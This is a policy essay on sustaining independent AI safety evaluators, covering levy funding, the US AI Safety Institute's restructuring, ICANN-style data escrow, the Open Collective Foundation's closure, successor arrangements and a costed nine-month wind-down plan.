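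The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a larger role for government, with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay a fee. The memo argues that private auditors under public supervision are a better choice than government testers because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. A president could presumably pressure the clearinghouse too, although the auditors would remain separate organisations with their own staff.

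### A compulsory levy

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise audit firms, is funded mainly by a compulsory fee. As PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains, the fee has to cover the regulator's annual budget, less what it gets from registration and annual fees. Brokers, dealers and public companies, generally those with shares worth more than $75 million, pay it. The budget determines the total, so a fall in share prices doesn't automatically reduce it, whereas a fall in capital spending would automatically reduce the total raised under the AI Assessment Fund.

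The PCAOB's funding is still exposed to politics because the SEC has to approve its budget. Thomson Reuters reported that the budget for 2026 fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the fee by 18.4% to $306 million, and that the PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 positions during the year. The chair's pay fell by 52%. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" and that the board must spend it responsibly.

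Atkins has a point, since companies can't refuse to pay and need some protection against waste. But whoever approves the budget can also weaken a regulator without abolishing it. A law could reduce this risk by fixing the budget for several years at a time.

An AI levy would also have far fewer payers. The PCAOB collects from thousands of companies, while a levy on the leading AI developers might fall on ten. If one of them failed, the others would have to pay noticeably more or the evaluators would have to manage with less money.

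The accounting fee pays only for the regulator, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. An AI levy could likewise fund a body that inspects and accredits evaluators, or it could pay the evaluators directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating such a body, but they don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

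### The US AI Safety Institute

A government institute doesn't need to please donors or sell its services. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart has had a much harder time.

The US AI Safety Institute started under President Biden. In June 2025, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Even so, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) kept a good deal of technical work among the centre's tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also added evaluating foreign models and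 resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

The more serious disruption came in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Burns's successor resigned after a few months. By November, the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

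The halt in publication may not have been total. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first reports of the ban. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since details of what a model can attack may help attackers. An executive order of 2 June had told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Senator Ted Budd supported that effort but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open results help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

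The centre is also short of money. It has about $15 million this year, including part of a loan, and the UK institute has almost six times as much, according to Transformer. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the AI tasks the administration has given it. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, Roll Call (2026) reported.

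The American centre never closed, and Transformer's sources said in July that it was still testing models. It kept much of its staff and access but lost most of its public output and some of its standing. The bill would make it harder to abolish. To make it independent, Congress would also have to protect its director from dismissal and require it to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details. Some people quoted by ABC News think, however, that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more influence and money.

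A government can also support evaluators it doesn't run. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests that a government develops itself or with contractors from those that outside organisations develop with grants. Grants seem safer if policy may change, because an evaluator that lost its grant could go on publishing with other donors' money, while a government office has to follow its new instructions.

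### Archives and escrow

The cheapest handover plan is to publish whatever is safe to publish. An evaluator can release its software and older tests under an open licence and ask a library or the Internet Archive to keep a copy. It should do this every few months while it is still operating, because staff may not have time during a closure.

Secret material needs a different arrangement, called data escrow, in which an organisation regularly deposits its records with a neutral third party that releases them only under agreed conditions. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, has used escrow since the registrar RegisterFly got into trouble in 2007. A registrar sells domain names and records who holds them. If it disappears with its records, its customers may be unable to prove that their names belong to them.

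Registrars must now deposit customer records with an escrow agent daily or weekly, depending on their size, according to Domain Incite's *DENIC kicks out NCC as ICANN’s sole escrow agent*. ICANN pays if they use its chosen agent. Under the early rules, described in WHTop's *ICANN and Iron Mountain Complete Registrar Data Escrow QA*, registrars encrypted the files, and the agent verified them, kept them for at least a year and had to release them within five business days of a request from ICANN.

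ICANN's *De-Accredited Registrar Transition Procedure* (2013) sets out how a failed registrar's domain names move to a new registrar. The failed registrar may suggest a successor, but ICANN can refuse, for example if the registrar is trying to escape its debts by moving customers to a sister company. For more than 1,000 names, ICANN normally holds a competition and scores applicants on whether they can move the names quickly and support the customers. For fewer, it usually picks from a pool of registrars it has already approved. ICANN had used the procedure in dozens of cases by 2013.

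In March 2019 the domain registrar AlpNames stopped serving its customers and its website went offline. ICANN ended AlpNames's accreditation on 15 March and, the same day, invited other registrars to apply by 21 March to take over about 680,000 domain names (Namazi, 2019, *ICANN Seeks Gaining Registrar for Bulk Transfer*). By 29 March it had chosen CentralNic, a London company, according to Bdaily's *Internet regulator transfers 680,000 domain names to London firm* (2019).

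It took only two weeks to find a new registrar for all those names, but escrow may not be the only reason. Domain Incite's *AlpNames could get PAID for abandoning its customers* noted that AlpNames used another company's software to manage its names, and that this company presumably still had up-to-date records. Escrow deposits can also be incomplete. ICANN said that when four earlier registrars failed without cooperating, their customers had to give the successor their billing details again.

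ICANN's system works partly because its contracts give it power over registrars. A registrar can't operate without ICANN's accreditation, and the accreditation agreement lets ICANN transfer the registrar's data to a successor when the agreement ends. Registrars also do much the same work as each other, and the successor earns income when customers renew their domain names. An organisation that took over an AI evaluator's records would mostly get more work, so somebody would have to pay it to accept them.

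Donors could require each evaluator they fund to deposit its test questions, scoring rules, raw results and notes on failed attempts with an escrow agent every month. The agent would release the files to a chosen successor if the evaluator's board voted to close, a court declared the evaluator insolvent, or it missed two deposits and didn't reply to letters. Once a year, another evaluator should try to run a test using only the deposited files, because the agent can confirm that the files open but can't tell whether another organisation could use them.

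An AI company might object to an outside agent holding evidence about its unreleased models. The agent could keep that evidence in a separate encrypted file and release it only with the company's consent or to a regulator with the legal power to demand it. The company could refuse consent, but it would have to do so openly, and the evidence would still exist if a court later asked for it.

### The Open Collective Foundation

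On 28 February 2024, the Open Collective Foundation, an American fiscal sponsor with over 600 projects, announced that it would dissolve at the end of the year. Strode (2024) explained in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024* that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to support that growth, and could no longer afford to fix the problem.

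Projects had ten months' notice, but some deadlines came much sooner. According to *Important update* (Strode, 2024), they could accept donations only until 15 March, employ people until 30 June, and spend or transfer their money until 30 September. A project that took three months to find a new sponsor would have been unable to accept donations for about ten weeks. Many other projects were presumably applying to the same sponsors at the time.

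The sponsorship programme ended on schedule. In October, *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported that many projects had found new sponsors or become charities themselves, and that many had ceased operations, but it gave no figures. Some of the projects that ceased operations may have been close to ending anyway, but a healthy project could also have failed because of its sponsor's accounting systems.

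ICANN moved 680,000 domain names as a group, but each of these projects had to arrange its own move. A sponsor could reduce this risk by arranging in advance for two or three others to take its projects if it closed. It could also charge more. One commenter on the announcement wrote that their organisation would have been glad to join even at a fee of 20% of its income. That is only one person's view, but a low fee doesn't help projects if it leaves the sponsor unable to run itself properly.

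An AI safety project with a sponsor should check the sponsor's accounts and have a second sponsor in mind. It should also insist on a written right to move its money, and keep control of its own software, web address and mailing list.

### Successors and access agreements

An evaluator can name its successor long before it needs one. Two organisations could each agree to consider taking over the other's work, and update the agreement every year. This is a weak promise, but a successor can't sensibly promise more without knowing what condition the work will be in. For a whole field, a pool like ICANN's approved registrars might work better. The AI Evaluator Forum, for instance, could keep a list of members willing to take over particular kinds of test.

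An access agreement could include a similar list. The AI company would approve two possible successors when it signed the contract, check a few of their staff in advance, and promise a decision on the rest within, say, three weeks. It would also let the old evaluator share its confidential findings with an approved successor. Some existing confidential contracts may contain such clauses.

A company may reasonably refuse to let an organisation it does not know take over access to its most valuable secrets. Choosing the successor from a list the company has already approved should address most of that concern. The company could still end the access, unless a law required outside evaluation.

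Secret tests would be safer from loss if two bodies held them, but also more likely to leak. If each body has a 3% chance of leaking a test in a given year, adding a second raises the total risk to about 6%. To reduce that risk, the second body could hold only an encrypted copy while a law firm held the key, so that a leak from either alone would not reveal the tests. The two bodies should also have different funders, or the same funding crash could close both.

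Keeping a test secret doesn't keep it useful forever. Esposito and Zhang model how well a question tells strong AI models apart as:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ (theta) is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far developers or their models have already been exposed to the question. The function φ (phi) is highest when θ equals c, that is, when the question is about as hard as the best models can manage. A leak raises z and can make a question worthless at once, while progress in AI raises c and gradually makes even unleaked questions worthless. The second body therefore needs a secure place to keep the test and people who will use it and write new questions.

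Having evaluators whose work overlaps would protect oversight best, because the successor would already have trained staff and its own access to AI models. It would also cost the most. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating advanced AI for safety, including those in government institutes. If two teams ran every test, the field could cover only about half as many dangers. Evaluators could instead repeat about a fifth of each other's most important tests, which would also help them find mistakes.

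When an evaluator closes, the best way to save its tacit knowledge is to move a whole team to the successor. Andersen's rivals did this by buying its offices. An evaluator can make this easier by avoiding contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor, and by paying a bonus to people who stay until the handover. It can't force staff to move, and some will get better offers from AI companies.

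### A nine-month wind-down

Suppose the 30-person evaluator from the endowment example loses its only large donor and has $8.1 million left, all unrestricted. It spends $30,000 per person per month, including $20,000 in pay, so the money would cover nine months of normal work. The board gives itself three months to find new money and then decides to close.

| Month | Staff | Money left before one-off costs | Main work |
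|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $7.20m | Tell staff, stop hiring, list every asset and contract |
| 2 | 30 | $6.30m | Approach donors and two possible successors, update the escrow deposit |
| 3 | 30 | $5.40m | Decide to close because no donor has committed |
| 4 | 30 | $4.50m | Announce the closure, accept no new assessments, ask AI companies to approve the successor |
| 5 | 26 | $3.72m | Run the same tests as the successor and compare scores |
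| 6 | 20 | $3.12m | Finish or publish current work, then move 12 staff to the successor |
| 7 | 8 | $2.88m | Answer the successor's questions, return AI companies' equipment |
| 8 | 4 | $2.76m | Pay debts, complete the accounts |
| 9 | 2 | $2.70m | File the final documents, pass on the remaining money |

The one-off costs come to $1.8 million. Two months' severance for the 18 people who don't move costs $720,000, and an extra month's pay for everyone who stays until their agreed date costs up to $600,000. The plan also budgets $400,000 for lawyers, accountants and insurance, and $80,000 for storage. The remaining $900,000 goes to the successor, which can use it to employ the 12 people who do move for two and a half months while it looks for more funding.

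If the board waited until the end of month seven, it would have $1.8 million. Severance for all 30 people would cost $1.2 million, and the lawyers, accountants, insurance and storage another $480,000. That would leave $120,000 for the handover, enough to employ four people for a month. The evaluator would have gained four more months of normal work and a slightly better chance of finding a donor, but lost most of its ability to hand over its work.

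| Asset | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Published reports, open software and retired tests | A university library and the Internet Archive |
| Secret tests, with scoring rules and past results | The successor, with an encrypted copy at a government institute |
| Notes on failed attempts | The successor, after staff remove anything they may not share |
| Evidence about unreleased models | The AI company, and the escrow agent if the contract allows it |
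| A team of 12 | The successor, if they accept its offer |
| Computers | The successor, after staff wipe them |
| Unspent restricted grants, if any | The donor, or another charity with the donor's consent |
| The evaluator's name | Nobody |

Some duties can't move with the assets. The successor can't take over a contract to assess a model unless the AI company agrees. It can keep the old reports online and retest a model, but it can't vouch for conclusions it didn't reach. Former staff usually stay bound by their own confidentiality agreements. The directors remain responsible for decisions they made before the closure and have to deal with creditors and the final tax return themselves.

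In month six, the evaluator should publish a short statement for each unfinished assessment, listing the tests it completed, how long it spent on them and what it never examined. Otherwise the AI company could truthfully announce that outside experts had looked at its model and reported no problems. If the evaluator has found something dangerous but can't finish checking it, it should tell the company at once and, where the law and its contract allow, a regulator.

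The plan is optimistic in several ways. Good staff might leave in month one, there might be no successor with room for 12 people, or the AI company might take until month eight to approve them. Even then, the evaluator would have updated its escrow deposit in month two, while everyone who understood the files was still there.

### What the protection costs

In the example, closing properly costs $4.5 million from month four onwards, not counting the gift to the successor. If ten similar evaluators each kept that much in reserve, they would hold $45 million that could otherwise pay for tests. A shared fund of $9 million could pay for two closures in a year. If each evaluator had a 10% chance of closing in a given year and the risks were independent, that would be enough in about 93% of years. The $36 million saved could run one of the evaluators for more than three years.

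Evaluators share donors, so their risks of closing probably aren't independent. A market crash could close five evaluators at once and leave the shared fund with far too little money. The fund should therefore hold safe assets such as government bonds, and evaluators that rely on the same donor should still keep some reserves of their own.

More secure funding will also help some organisations that ought to close. A weak evaluator with five years of guaranteed income can go on producing poor work. Wind-down money carries less of this risk than general reserves do, because an evaluator can use it only to close. Donors could also pay other evaluators to repeat some of the tests and check the results halfway through a long grant.

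If the review is bad, the handover plan should be much smaller. The evaluator should still treat its staff decently and publish what it did, so that readers can judge its old reports. But nobody needs to continue a test that doesn't work, and the successor should be free to hire two good people without taking on the rest.
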